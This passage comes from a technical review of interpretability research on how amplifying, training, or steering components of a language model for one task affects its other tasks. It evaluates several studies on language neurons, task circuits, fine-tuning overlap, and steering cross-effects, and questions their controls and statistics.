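The method of intervention may have added to the damage. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) compared several ways of making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language and found that adding to the neurons' activations worked better than replacing them, probably because it disturbs the model less. Rahmanisa and colleagues also don't compare their language neurons with the same number of random neurons. Their alternative set, neurons that were active on every sentence in a language, did much more harm. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, for example, strengthening those for French cut the French BLEU score from 14.0 to 0.1. But that set had 6,153 neurons, compared with 220 language neurons, so the comparison is little evidence of how much the choice of neurons matters.

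Layer order may explain the asymmetry in GPT-2, but it should matter less between languages. *Language-Specific Neurons* found that the neurons for individual languages are mostly in the first and last layers, so one language's neurons don't generally come before another's. Other layers also carry information about language. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) compared parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French inside Llama 3.2 1B. At the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. A push towards the wrong language could therefore conflict with information throughout the network. Interference between languages can still be asymmetric. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) found this in *Interference Matrix* by training small models on pairs drawn from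 83 languages.

### English neurons

English behaved differently from the other languages. Strengthening English neurons reliably lowered accuracy on XWinograd across the six models, although English had the fewest neurons in each, between 9 and 114. Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that these neurons may help with reasoning rather than move knowledge between languages.

*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. In its experiments on a different model, switching off the English neurons barely affected performance in English. It's hard to see how these neurons could be important for reasoning if the model does just as well without them. The paper also suggests that there are so few English neurons because models use English as a pivot between languages. Most neurons that serve English may therefore also serve nearly every other language,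 so the selection method classifies them as general.

If so, the neurons labelled English are a small remainder that the model doesn't depend on, and the harm comes from forcing them to be active. Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to their highest values would help test this.

Switching neurons off also needs care in these models. When Rahmanisa and colleagues set the English neurons to zero on Indonesian prompts, the English answer became relatively more likely in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This is probably because activations in these models can fall slightly below zero, so if the English neurons are usually negative on Indonesian text, setting them to zero raises their activation.

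### Doubling and silencing task neurons

In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied four tasks in English: recognising names, splitting sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. Their method, NeuronLLM, looks for "good" neurons, which help the model with a task, and "bad" neurons, which hinder it.

Every task had the same format, with four lettered options, and each question was asked three times with the options in different orders. Each neuron's contribution was then estimated by raising its activation from zero to its normal value in 16 steps and adding up the gradient of the correct option's probability at each step. Because this probability is relative to the other three options, a neuron does not score higher for making all four letters more likely. The neurons with the highest totals over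 five example questions are labelled good, and those with the lowest are labelled bad.

Enhancing a task means doubling the outputs of its good neurons and setting those of its bad neurons to zero. Degrading it means doing the reverse. Changing 100 neurons in LLaMA 2 7B, about 0.03% of the total, produced an average relative accuracy gain of 16.7% or loss of 51.4% across the four tasks. Changing random neurons raised accuracy by less than 1%.

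Some neurons appeared on the lists for more than one task. Enhancing 100 of these shared neurons improved all four tasks in all three models tested. In LLaMA 2 7B the average gain was 11.2%, about two thirds of the gain from choosing neurons separately for each task. Enhancing shared components can therefore help several tasks at once, which would be surprising if sharing mainly caused competition. But all four tasks used the same prompt format, so the shared neurons may have more to do with answering multiple-choice questions than with language or reasoning.

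Li and colleagues then removed the shared neurons and tested the remaining, more specific ones. Degrading one task through these neurons had little effect on the others, but enhancing a task sometimes improved the others too.

### The threshold account

They explain this difference with thresholds. Suppose two tasks would both benefit from an ability such as recognising negation, but the model's version of it is weak, strong enough to help with the first task but not the second. Amplifying the first task's neurons strengthens the ability until it also helps with the second task, which suddenly improves. Silencing those neurons doesn't affect the second task, because the ability wasn't contributing to it.

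This resembles the view of Akhtar and colleagues that a low baseline often means a circuit is present but contributes too weakly. It would also explain why we can't predict the effects of amplifying neurons from the effects of silencing them.

The only evidence for thresholds is the pattern they're meant to explain. Li and colleagues call the account intuitive and leave a theoretical explanation to future work. They neither identify an ability that two tasks share nor measure a threshold. One could test the account by raising the multiplier gradually. If the account is right, the second task's performance should jump rather than improve steadily. Silencing the ability should also hurt the second task once the ability is above the threshold.

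Measuring performance by accuracy could produce the same pattern without any threshold, because accuracy changes only when the model chooses a different option. If the second task's wrong answers were mostly wrong by small margins and its right answers were right by wide ones, a small push in the helpful direction would correct many answers, while an equal push in the other direction would introduce few errors. Log-odds would show whether the two pushes had different effects. The contrast may also look starker than it is, because degradation affected the target task about three times as much as enhancement did, which makes any effect on other tasks look small by comparison.

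### Sentiment against commonsense

The threshold account describes how one task can help another, but Li and colleagues also found two tasks that interfere with each other. In LLaMA 2 7B, enhancing sentiment lowered accuracy on commonsense questions by 11.8%, and enhancing commonsense reasoning lowered accuracy on sentiment by 18.3%.

This is a better test of asymmetry than the one in GPT-2. Both tasks started at 56% accuracy, and each intervention raised accuracy on its own task by 10.7%, so the baselines and the strengths of the interventions can't easily explain the difference. Each intervention gained about 18 correct answers on its own task, out of 300 question versions. Commonsense reasoning lost about 20 correct answers when sentiment was enhanced, and sentiment lost about 31 when commonsense reasoning was enhanced.

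A gap of 11 answers is small, though, especially since the 300 versions come from only 100 questions. A stricter measure counts a question as understood only if the model gets at least two of its three versions right. By that measure, the losses were three and nine questions. The evidence for harm in both directions is stronger than the evidence for a difference between them, which would take more questions and more pairs of tasks to confirm.

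It's also unclear that amplification caused the harm. To enhance commonsense reasoning, Li and colleagues doubled 100 neurons and silenced 400. For sentiment, they doubled 720 and silenced 480. The more damaging intervention therefore mostly silenced neurons. Perhaps sentiment suffered because some of the 400 neurons that hinder commonsense reasoning are useful for judging sentiment. Li and colleagues also doubled the good neurons and silenced the bad ones in separate runs, which would settle this, but they report those results only for the target task.

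### Training only the selected components

Researchers can also use amplification to decide which weights to train. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical word problems, using four Gemma and OLMo models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of school-level word problems from templates.

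They start by finding the point where a solution goes wrong. For each problem, they collect one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model. They then give the model longer and longer beginnings of the incorrect solution and let it finish each one with its most likely tokens. The first token that changes the final answer from right to wrong is the pivotal token. In the incorrect solution to one problem, about the pupils in a school year, the model correctly calculated that there were 29 boys and noted that 6 girls were absent. It then wrote "but no" where a correct solution would continue "but the". The model still reached the right answer when given only the text before "no", so "no" was the pivotal token. When the model's usual answer is wrong, they look instead for the token in a correct solution that corrects the answer.

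Next, they look for components that favour the better token at that point. They give each component i a mask value m_i between 0 and 1 and multiply its output by 1 + m_i, so that a value of 1 doubles the output and a value of 0 leaves it alone. They train only the mask values, to minimise

L = −(logit of the better token − logit of the worse token) + λ Σ_i m_i

The last term penalises large masks, so only the most useful components keep a value above zero. In Gemma 2 2B, this left about 4,000 MLP neurons and 316 parts of attention heads, or 1.59% of the components the mask covers.

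Finally, they remove the doubling, which they used to find components that could help. They then strengthen the selected components by training their weights for up to 50 steps, again to favour the better token. The finished model has no amplified activations.

Accuracy on new GSM-Symbolic problems rose by 11.4 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, from 41.1% to 52.5%, and by 4.4 to 7.4 points in the other three models. To check for side effects, Prakash and colleagues tested the models on the science and humanities parts of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. None of the models trained with a mask lost more than 0.7 points on any of these tests.

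### Whether the mask protects other tasks

Prakash and colleagues also ran the training without the mask, allowing every component to change. The results don't fit very well with the idea that other abilities survived because the masked training changed so few components.

They did this with two kinds of training data. One used the pivotal tokens described above. The other used the first token where the correct and incorrect solutions differ, a cruder rule that counts even a comma in place of a full stop. The table gives the average gain over the four models and the worst result on any side-effect test, in percentage points.

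| Training data | Components trained | Average gain in mathematics | Worst side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pivotal token | Selected | 7.2 | −0.6 |
| Pivotal token | All | 7.5 | −0.6 |
| First difference | Selected | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| First difference | All | 4.8 | −4.0 |

The mask made no real difference to the gains or the side effects with pivotal tokens, but it may have helped with the cruder data. Gemma 2 9B gained about 4 points in mathematics either way, but lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA without the mask and 0.4 with it. Gemma 2 2B also had larger side effects without the mask, but it gained 9.1 points in mathematics, compared with 2.9 with the mask, so the training had a stronger effect overall.

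The most likely reason for the small side effects is that the training lasted at most 50 steps and targeted tokens that decided the answer. Spreading such a small update over the whole model doesn't necessarily do more damage than concentrating it in 1% of the components. The update may also have been concentrated even without the mask, since components that have little effect on the better token receive small gradients.

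### What broad tests can miss

The side-effect tests may also have missed some damage. Prakash and colleagues compared their method with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model's own weights. They tried several learning rates, which control the size of each training step. At the highest rate, training OLMo 2 7B on mathematics problems with LoRA cut its accuracy on GSM-Symbolic from 73.9% to 44.2%. Yet its scores rose slightly on both parts of MMLU and by 1.6 points on TriviaQA, and fell by 2.1 points on TruthfulQA.

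The model lost 30 points on school mathematics, but its score on a science test that includes elementary and high school mathematics didn't reflect the loss. A similar loss in some other narrow skill, such as writing verse or following a required format, could easily have gone unnoticed in the masked and unmasked models. These tests are good evidence that the model's general knowledge survived, but much weaker evidence that no other task suffered.

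### When the choice of neurons matters

The evidence that the choice of components matters is stronger when training is longer. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025) selected language neurons by the same entropy score that Rahmanisa and colleagues used. They trained only the weights of those neurons, on up to 100 million tokens of text in each of 12 languages, including Welsh, Maltese and Nepali. This improved performance in the target languages, while Llama-3.1-8B's average score on general benchmarks fell only from 63.1 to 63.0.

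Training random sets of neurons of the same size, with the same settings, didn't fully preserve general abilities, and neither did LoRA or training the whole model. So training only a small part of the model wasn't enough to protect its other abilities, and the choice of neurons also mattered.

Language neurons therefore did a lot of harm when Rahmanisa and colleagues forced them to be active, but almost none when Gurgurov and colleagues trained them. A plausible reason is that training leaves inactive neurons inactive. Gurgurov and colleagues found that training changed the vectors that the neurons write more than their other weights, particularly in later layers. If a Welsh neuron is inactive on an English question, changing the vector it writes does not affect the answer. Setting the neuron to a fixed high value makes it active on English questions too, so it can affect the answer.

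IA³, which learns multipliers for some of the model's activations, was the only other method in the comparison that fully preserved general abilities. It is a trained form of amplification, so it also leaves inactive neurons inactive. But it has only about 0.5 million trainable parameters, so it may have preserved other abilities by changing the model very little.

This explanation needs a direct test. Gurgurov and colleagues selected neurons specific to one of their 12 languages relative to the other 11. English wasn't among them, so some of the "Welsh" neurons may well be active on English text. Measuring how active these neurons are on the general benchmarks would show how much their inactivity could protect performance there.

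The explanation also doesn't predict whether an effect will be positive or negative. When Li and colleagues doubled neurons' activations, tasks with the same prompt format could affect one another because they probably shared many active neurons, but some tasks improved and others got worse. The explanation does predict that multiplying the activations of language neurons should harm other languages much less than setting them to fixed values, even when both interventions help the target language equally. Rahmanisa and colleagues didn't try multiplying the activations, and they report effects on accuracy only for fixed values.

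## Whether tasks use the same circuits, and whether sharing causes the damage

Akhtar and colleagues assumed that arithmetic and poetry each have their own neurons, which compete for room. Two tasks could also interfere because they share some components, so that changing those components for one task changes them for the other. Comparing these explanations requires knowing which components each task uses, and the answer depends a lot on how researchers look for them.

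### Shared heads in GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), an early comparison, found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium share a lot of their circuitry. The first task is indirect object identification. For example, if Matthew and Robert are at school and Robert gives someone a ring, the model should name Matthew as the recipient. In the second task, the model reads a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then gives the colour of one of them.

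Patching identified the most important attention heads for each task. Of these 32 heads, 25 (78%) were important for both tasks, four only for the names task and three only for the colours task. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has been repeated, and later heads use this to choose which earlier word to copy.

GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Merullo and colleagues took the four heads that mattered only for the name task and forced them to attend to the two wrong colours, which they then suppressed. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. The researchers had to identify the wrong colours themselves, so the model didn't learn to do the task better on its own. Still, the experiment shows that activating one task's components can help another task, so reuse doesn't have to cause harm.

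An overlap of 78% is also unusually high. When Merullo and colleagues added two less similar tasks, recalling capital cities and choosing a plausible end year for an event, only 17% to 25% of the components important for each new task were also important for the original ones. Those percentages are shares of the new task's circuit alone. As a share of all the components in either circuit, which is how the 78% was calculated, the overlap would be about 7% to 10%. The overlap between the original two tasks was smaller in larger models. Of the ten heads that most directly affected each task's answer, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

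### Six tasks in newer models

Li and Subramani made a much broader comparison, using the method described earlier. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard science questions in the ARC benchmark. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

Their two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, differ in how they calculate the gradient. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important component. RelP uses a modified gradient that treats some of the network's nonlinear steps as fixed.

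The first check compared each circuit with a matched random set of components. The score is the accuracy left after ablating the random set minus the accuracy left after ablating the circuit, divided by the model's normal accuracy. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the average score was 0.56 with EAP-IG and 0.11 with RelP. At 0.56, a model that normally gets 80% right would score about 45 percentage points lower with the circuit ablated than with the random set ablated.

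But a component can matter for addition simply because it matters for everything. To test for this, Li and Subramani also ablated each task's circuit and measured the effect on the other tasks. Let Δ(A, B) be the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit for task B. With six tasks, the specificity gap for A is

G_A = Δ(A, A) − (1/5) Σ_{B≠A} Δ(A, B)

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 20 points on average. The gap is then 40 points. A gap of zero means a task's own circuit is no more important to it than the circuits for other tasks. The table gives the average gap over the six tasks, in percentage points.

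| Model | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and blocks are hardly specific when found with EAP-IG, and when found with RelP they are specific only in the two Gemma models. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific with either method. The results were similar when Li and Subramani replaced the ablated components' outputs with averages instead of zeros.

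### Why the larger components look shared

The circuits that EAP-IG finds for two different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56, mostly because they contain the same MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits, and 14 of these are MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in a sentence about a gift. These components seem to do general work that many tasks need.

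Some of this overlap is unavoidable, though. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a typical EAP-IG circuit contains about 22 of them. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18, so their overlap can't be lower than 0.69.

Ablating that many blocks would probably ruin the model's performance on any task. The specificity gap would then be close to zero even if some blocks were specialised. It's also unclear how Li and Subramani built a matched random set for these circuits, since so few blocks remain outside them.

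Their results with smaller circuits support this concern. When they kept only the top 1% of components for each prompt instead of the top 10%, the addition circuit was specific in most models. When they kept 5% or more, heads and blocks were mostly not specific.

Addition also stood out when each pair of circuits was split into a shared part and two exclusive parts. The split included only components in the top 10% for every example. For the other five tasks, ablating the shared part did the most damage. But ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. Addition therefore seems to depend on some heads or blocks that matter much less for the other tasks.

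### What counts as the arithmetic circuit

The evidence for specialised neurons is stronger. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the roughly 850 neurons in the EAP-IG circuit for addition removed all accuracy on addition. Ablating the other tasks' circuits did much less damage to addition, although those circuits were nearly three times as large on average.

The specificity gap doesn't correct for circuit size, which makes other results harder to interpret. In the same model, the neuron circuit for the colour questions has about 6,900 neurons, while those for the other tasks average about 1,200. Ablating the colour circuit might do more damage partly because it's larger.

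A bigger problem is that most of the neurons that matter for one addition problem don't consistently matter for others. In the median example, only about 4% of the top neurons belong to the task's circuit. For heads and blocks, the median is 89% with EAP-IG and 78% with RelP.

The neurons that do recur may not carry out the main computation. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same when they ablated recurring features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B. But when they ablated the most important features for each sentence, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence's template, while the features that select the right name differ between sentences.

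The choice of attribution method adds further uncertainty. For heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlap by 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlap by 0.56. Changing the method therefore usually changes the circuit more than changing the task does under EAP-IG.

It is misleading to talk about "the arithmetic circuit" without giving the method, the type of component and the threshold for including it. Some neurons clearly matter more for addition than for other tasks, at least in the models that Li and Subramani studied. But we can't tell how much arithmetic and poetry share by comparing one list of neurons for each. Akhtar and colleagues used yet another method, choosing neurons by average activation, and didn't test by ablation whether arithmetic depends on them.

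### Counting connections and active neurons

Tasks can also use the same components in different ways. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They built circuits from connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from an altered prompt.

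The median overlap between two tasks' circuits was 0.11, even though every MLP block appeared in every circuit. This is possible because a block can exchange information with different components in each task. When Hanna and colleagues removed the connections common to all tasks, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median overlap only fell to 0.10.

The choice of measure can make a task's neurons look mostly specific to that task or mostly shared with others. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 tasks in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Qwen3 4B. Most neurons active on one task were also active on others, and some were active on all 15. Li and Subramani, by contrast, found almost no overlap between neuron circuits except for the two sets of science questions.

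Wang and colleagues count a neuron as active on a task if the absolute value of its average activation is above a small threshold. This doesn't test whether the answer depends on the neuron. Attribution instead selects neurons whose activation changes when the answer changes. A neuron with an activation of 2 on every prompt would count as shared by all 15 tasks under Wang and colleagues' measure, but attribution would place it in no circuit, because its activation is the same on the original and altered prompts.

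Both measures can miss important neurons. The constant neuron might supply something that later layers need on every prompt, which an ablation would reveal but attribution wouldn't. And if a neuron's activation is 1 on half of a task's examples and −1 on the other half, its average is zero, so Wang and colleagues would count it as inactive even if its sign determined the answer.

They also added eight small trainable modules, called experts, to each model and trained it on each task separately. For each task, they looked at the four experts the model relied on most. Many experts served several tasks, but this was inevitable because picking four of the eight experts for each of fifteen tasks means that each expert serves 7.5 tasks on average.

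The most useful measure of overlap depends on how someone strengthens the model. Amplifying the constant neuron could disrupt every task because it is always active, so overlap between active neurons is a better guide to the side effects of amplification than overlap between attribution circuits. The side effects of training depend on which weights change and whether the other task uses them.

### Overlap and damage after fine-tuning

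Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether overlap predicts the damage from training. (A different group developed NeuronLLM.) They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and LLaMA 2 7B on six datasets, two each for judging sentiment, answering questions about a passage and translating English into French.

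For each dataset, one study used attribution to find the 400 most important connections in the model fine-tuned on it. The study then compared 24 ordered pairs of datasets from different kinds of task. Fine-tuning on the first dataset generally lowered performance on the second, and the study reports that in all four models, the loss was greater when the two datasets shared more of these connections.

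The figures in their appendix seem to support this convincingly only for Qwen2 0.5B. The ordinary correlation, calculated from the 24 printed pairs, is 0.55 for Qwen2 0.5B, 0.26 for Llama 3.2 1B, −0.06 for GPT-2 Small and −0.28 for LLaMA 2 7B. With 24 independent pairs, a correlation would have to be above about 0.40 to be statistically significant, and these pairs aren't independent because they reuse the same six datasets. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 for GPT-2 Small, so either the printed figures differ from the ones they analysed or there is an error.

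Datasets with similar overlaps can also have very different effects. In Llama 3.2 1B, three datasets each overlapped 31% to 32% with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Fine-tuning on CoQA, which also contains questions about passages, raised the SQuAD score by 312%. Fine-tuning on translations of software text lowered it by 13%, and fine-tuning on film reviews lowered it by 90%.

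The overlap also doesn't predict which task damages the other more. The table shows the relative losses on SQuAD after fine-tuning on Yelp, a set of customer reviews labelled positive or negative, and on Yelp after fine-tuning on SQuAD. The last column gives the reported overlaps for the two directions, which differ slightly.

| Model | SQuAD loss after Yelp | Yelp loss after SQuAD | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
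| GPT-2 Small | 67% | 84% | 32.5%, 33.5% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 9.5% | 58% | 30.5%, 33.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 8.4% | 26.8%, 28.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.6% | 2.2% | 44.5%, 46.8% |

Yelp training did far more harm than SQuAD training in Llama 3.2 1B, but far less in Qwen2 0.5B. LLaMA 2 7B had the highest overlap and lost almost nothing in either direction, though it is also much larger than the other two models. Still, it's hard to see how overlap alone could explain this table.

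### Learning the wrong kind of answer

Some of the damage may come from the model learning to give a different kind of answer. Li and colleagues score sentiment by accuracy, and guessing between two labels would give about 50%. If GPT-2 Small lost 84% of its accuracy on Yelp, it got at most 16% right. It had probably stopped answering with either label after learning to answer questions from a passage, in which case we can't tell from its accuracy whether it could still recognise a positive review.

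The results for Llama 3.2 1B fit this explanation well. Fine-tuning it on either sentiment dataset lowered its performance on each question-answering and translation dataset by between 53% and 99%. In the rest of the 24 comparisons, its performance never fell by more than 30%. Yet the average overlap was almost the same in the two groups, at 29% and 28%. A model trained to reply with a single sentiment label may well do the same when asked for a translation.

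This pattern is much weaker in the other three models, so it can't be the whole explanation. But it resembles the damage from forcing language neurons to be active, which seemed to push models into the wrong language. In both cases, a model's score could fall sharply even though the model keeps most of the ability it needs.

Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the models' internal representations most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where the model is close to choosing its output. The layers whose attention patterns changed most didn't necessarily have the most important connections. A component can matter for a task without changing much during training, so counting shared components may be a poor way to estimate how much training on one task will disturb another.

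### Freezing the shared components

Li and colleagues then identified the components that two tasks shared, froze their weights and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine cases they report, performance on the second task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the relative improvement on the second task.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Improvement |
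| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Translation | Questions | 3.54% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Questions | Translation | 45.74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sentiment | Translation | 7.91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sentiment | Questions | 41.93% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Questions | Translation | 84.34% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Translation | Questions | 44.47% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Translation | Sentiment | 2.05% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Sentiment | Questions | 83.82% |
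| Qwen2 0.5B | Sentiment | Translation | 77.99% |

These percentages don't show how much of the lost performance the model recovered. Suppose fine-tuning on sentiment lowers a question-answering score from 60 to 6, a loss of 90%. An improvement of 41.93% would raise the score from 6 to about 8.5, recovering less than 5% of what the model had lost. Li and colleagues don't say which datasets they used for each row, so we can't calculate the share it actually recovered.

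The improvement is consistent, but freezing any large part of a model might produce it. Li and colleagues don't report a control that freezes an equally large random set of components of the same type. Another experiment in the paper suggests that this control could matter a great deal. Replacing the signals on the 400 most important connections with signals from an altered prompt lowered performance by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random connections lowered it by 44% to 67%, more than half as much in every case.

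Frozen components also can't learn the first task, so the model may have learned less of it. Freezing every weight would perfectly protect the second task, but the model would learn nothing new. Li and colleagues don't report first-task scores for the partly frozen models or the number of weights they froze, so reduced learning could explain some or all of the improvement.

A fairer comparison would train each version of the model until it reached the same score on the first task. One version would freeze the shared components, another would freeze random components of the same types with the same number of weights, and a third would freeze components important only for the second task. If sharing is especially harmful, freezing the shared components should preserve the second task best. If all three versions preserved it equally well, freezing any part of the model would help, and researchers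 wouldn't need to know which components the tasks share.

### Finding a direction

Even if the freezing result holds up under these controls, it won't explain the asymmetry, because overlap is the same in both directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, freezing the shared components improved translation by 46% after training on question answering, but improved question answering by only 4% after training on translation. The weights that Li and colleagues froze should have been much the same in both cases.

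Hanna and colleagues use two measures that do have a direction. One, which they call recall, is the share of task B's circuit that also belongs to task A's circuit. Their circuits for matching a verb to its subject contain 0.71% of a model's connections on average, compared with 3.00% for naming an object's colour. If the verb circuit lay entirely inside the colour circuit, all of the verb circuit would be shared, but only 24% of the colour circuit would be. Training on the colour task might then disturb the whole verb circuit, while training on verb agreement would leave most of the colour circuit unchanged.

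Hanna and colleagues' other measure is how well a model can do task B when only the circuit for task A is working normally. It also accounts for how important the shared connections are, so it might predict interference better than recall, which mostly reflects the sizes of the circuits. But they didn't strengthen the model for either task, so they don't test whether either measure predicts interference. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments can't test the effect of circuit size either, because they gave every task a circuit of 400 connections.

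For now, shared components are best seen as places where training on one task can affect another. The freezing experiment suggests that some of the damage passes through them, but how much is uncertain without a random control. Which task suffers more must depend on something else, such as the kind of output the model has learned to produce or how easily each task's score falls.

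## Steering one behaviour and measuring 66 others

The experiments so far compare a handful of tasks, so it is hard to tell whether an asymmetry is general or specific to one pair. Ong and colleagues measured thousands of directed effects by steering three language models towards one behaviour at a time, such as thoroughness, empathy or refusal, and scoring the answers for 66 others.

### From steering directions to a matrix

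To find the steering direction for a behaviour, they take about 50 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair calls for the behaviour and the other discourages it. They record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, average the differences between the two, and scale the result to length 1. They then add this vector, v, to the stream at every token while the model reads a new prompt and writes its answer:

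h′ = h + α n̄ v

Here h is the stream's vector at the chosen layer, n̄ is the typical length of such a vector, and α sets the strength. At α = 0.02, the added vector is about 2% as long as the one it changes.

The models are Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Within each model, the experiment adds every direction at the same layer, near the middle of the network. Any asymmetry between two behaviours therefore can't come from steering one at an earlier layer than the other, which was a serious problem with the GPT-2 experiment.

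Different prompts reveal different side effects. A request for a poem about the sea, for example, is unlikely to show whether a model has become quicker to refuse. Ong and colleagues therefore use six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset customers, creative writing, and requests that might be harmful. For each behaviour, they find the widest range of α, from negative to positive, that leaves the text fluent. They then generate four answers to each prompt at each of five strengths in that range, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model across all behaviours.

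A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, scores every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each of the 96 prompts, a straight line is fitted to the scores for behaviour j as α increases for behaviour i. The average slope is M_ij, one entry in the cross-effect matrix. Multiplying it by the width of the α range gives the total change in the score.

To test whether an entry differs from zero, they compute

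t_ij = M_ij / (σ_ij / √96)

where σ_ij is the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts. Each model has more than 3,000 entries to test, so even if no behaviour affected any other, we would expect a 5% threshold alone to let through more than 150 false positives. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives below 5% of the effects they report.

They also steered in a random direction, the kind of control that Akhtar and colleagues lacked. This changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. But the control covered only six cells and one random seed, and it is easy to pass because the model may make little use of a random direction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder control, a direction computed in the usual way from examples with shuffled labels.

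### One pattern behind most of the effects

Steering had a significant effect in 33% of the pairs tested in Gemma 3 4B, 49% in Gemma 3 12B and 50% in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering one behaviour therefore changed an average of 22 to 33 of the 66 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative.

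A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It assigns one number to each steered behaviour and one to each measured behaviour, and the product of the two approximates the effect of steering the first on the second. The pattern roughly contrasts elaborate answers with terse ones, with initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching at one end and punchy writing and minimal answers at the other.

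The 67 scores measure more than answer length. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern in the scores explains only 9% to 10% of their variance. The elaboration pattern also remained after Ong and colleagues removed the usual effect of longer answers on the judge's scores. Still, the steered behaviours' numbers in that pattern correlated at 0.93 or higher with how much steering towards each behaviour lengthened the answers. Much of the matrix seems to reflect whether steering makes the model say more or less.

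Steering Gemma 3 4B towards minimal answers made it give fewer examples, a fall of 0.92 points. This is a different process from tasks competing for capacity, because a model steered to be brief will leave out examples however much capacity it has.

### Pairs with opposite signs

Many pairs of behaviours affect each other significantly in both directions. In 18% to 26% of these pairs, the two effects have opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough.

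Noise is unlikely to explain the opposite signs. Ong and colleagues randomly split the prompts in half 200 times, and both effects kept their signs in both halves for 95% to 100% of the opposite-signed pairs.

The result also doesn't depend on how we name the behaviours. If we replaced thoroughness with superficiality, the steering direction and the score would both reverse, so both effects would change sign and the pair would still have opposite signs. But a single negative effect can become positive if we rename one of the behaviours, so a negative entry in this matrix isn't necessarily damage.

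Competition for capacity can't easily produce effects with opposite signs, because in the formula for allocated capacity, strengthening either of two overlapping features can only lower the other's capacity.

The elaboration pattern can make two behaviours affect each other in opposite directions, because each behaviour has one number for how much steering towards it changes elaboration and another for how much elaboration changes its score. Suppose more elaborate answers score higher on both thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure. Steering towards thoroughness makes answers more elaborate, so it would also increase uncertainty disclosure. But steering towards uncertainty disclosure might make answers less elaborate, perhaps because the model states its doubts and stops, and this would reduce thoroughness.

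This is only a guess about one pair. It's unlikely to explain all the pairs, because 80% to 85% of the significant effects keep their sign after subtracting the elaboration pattern.

### Similar directions

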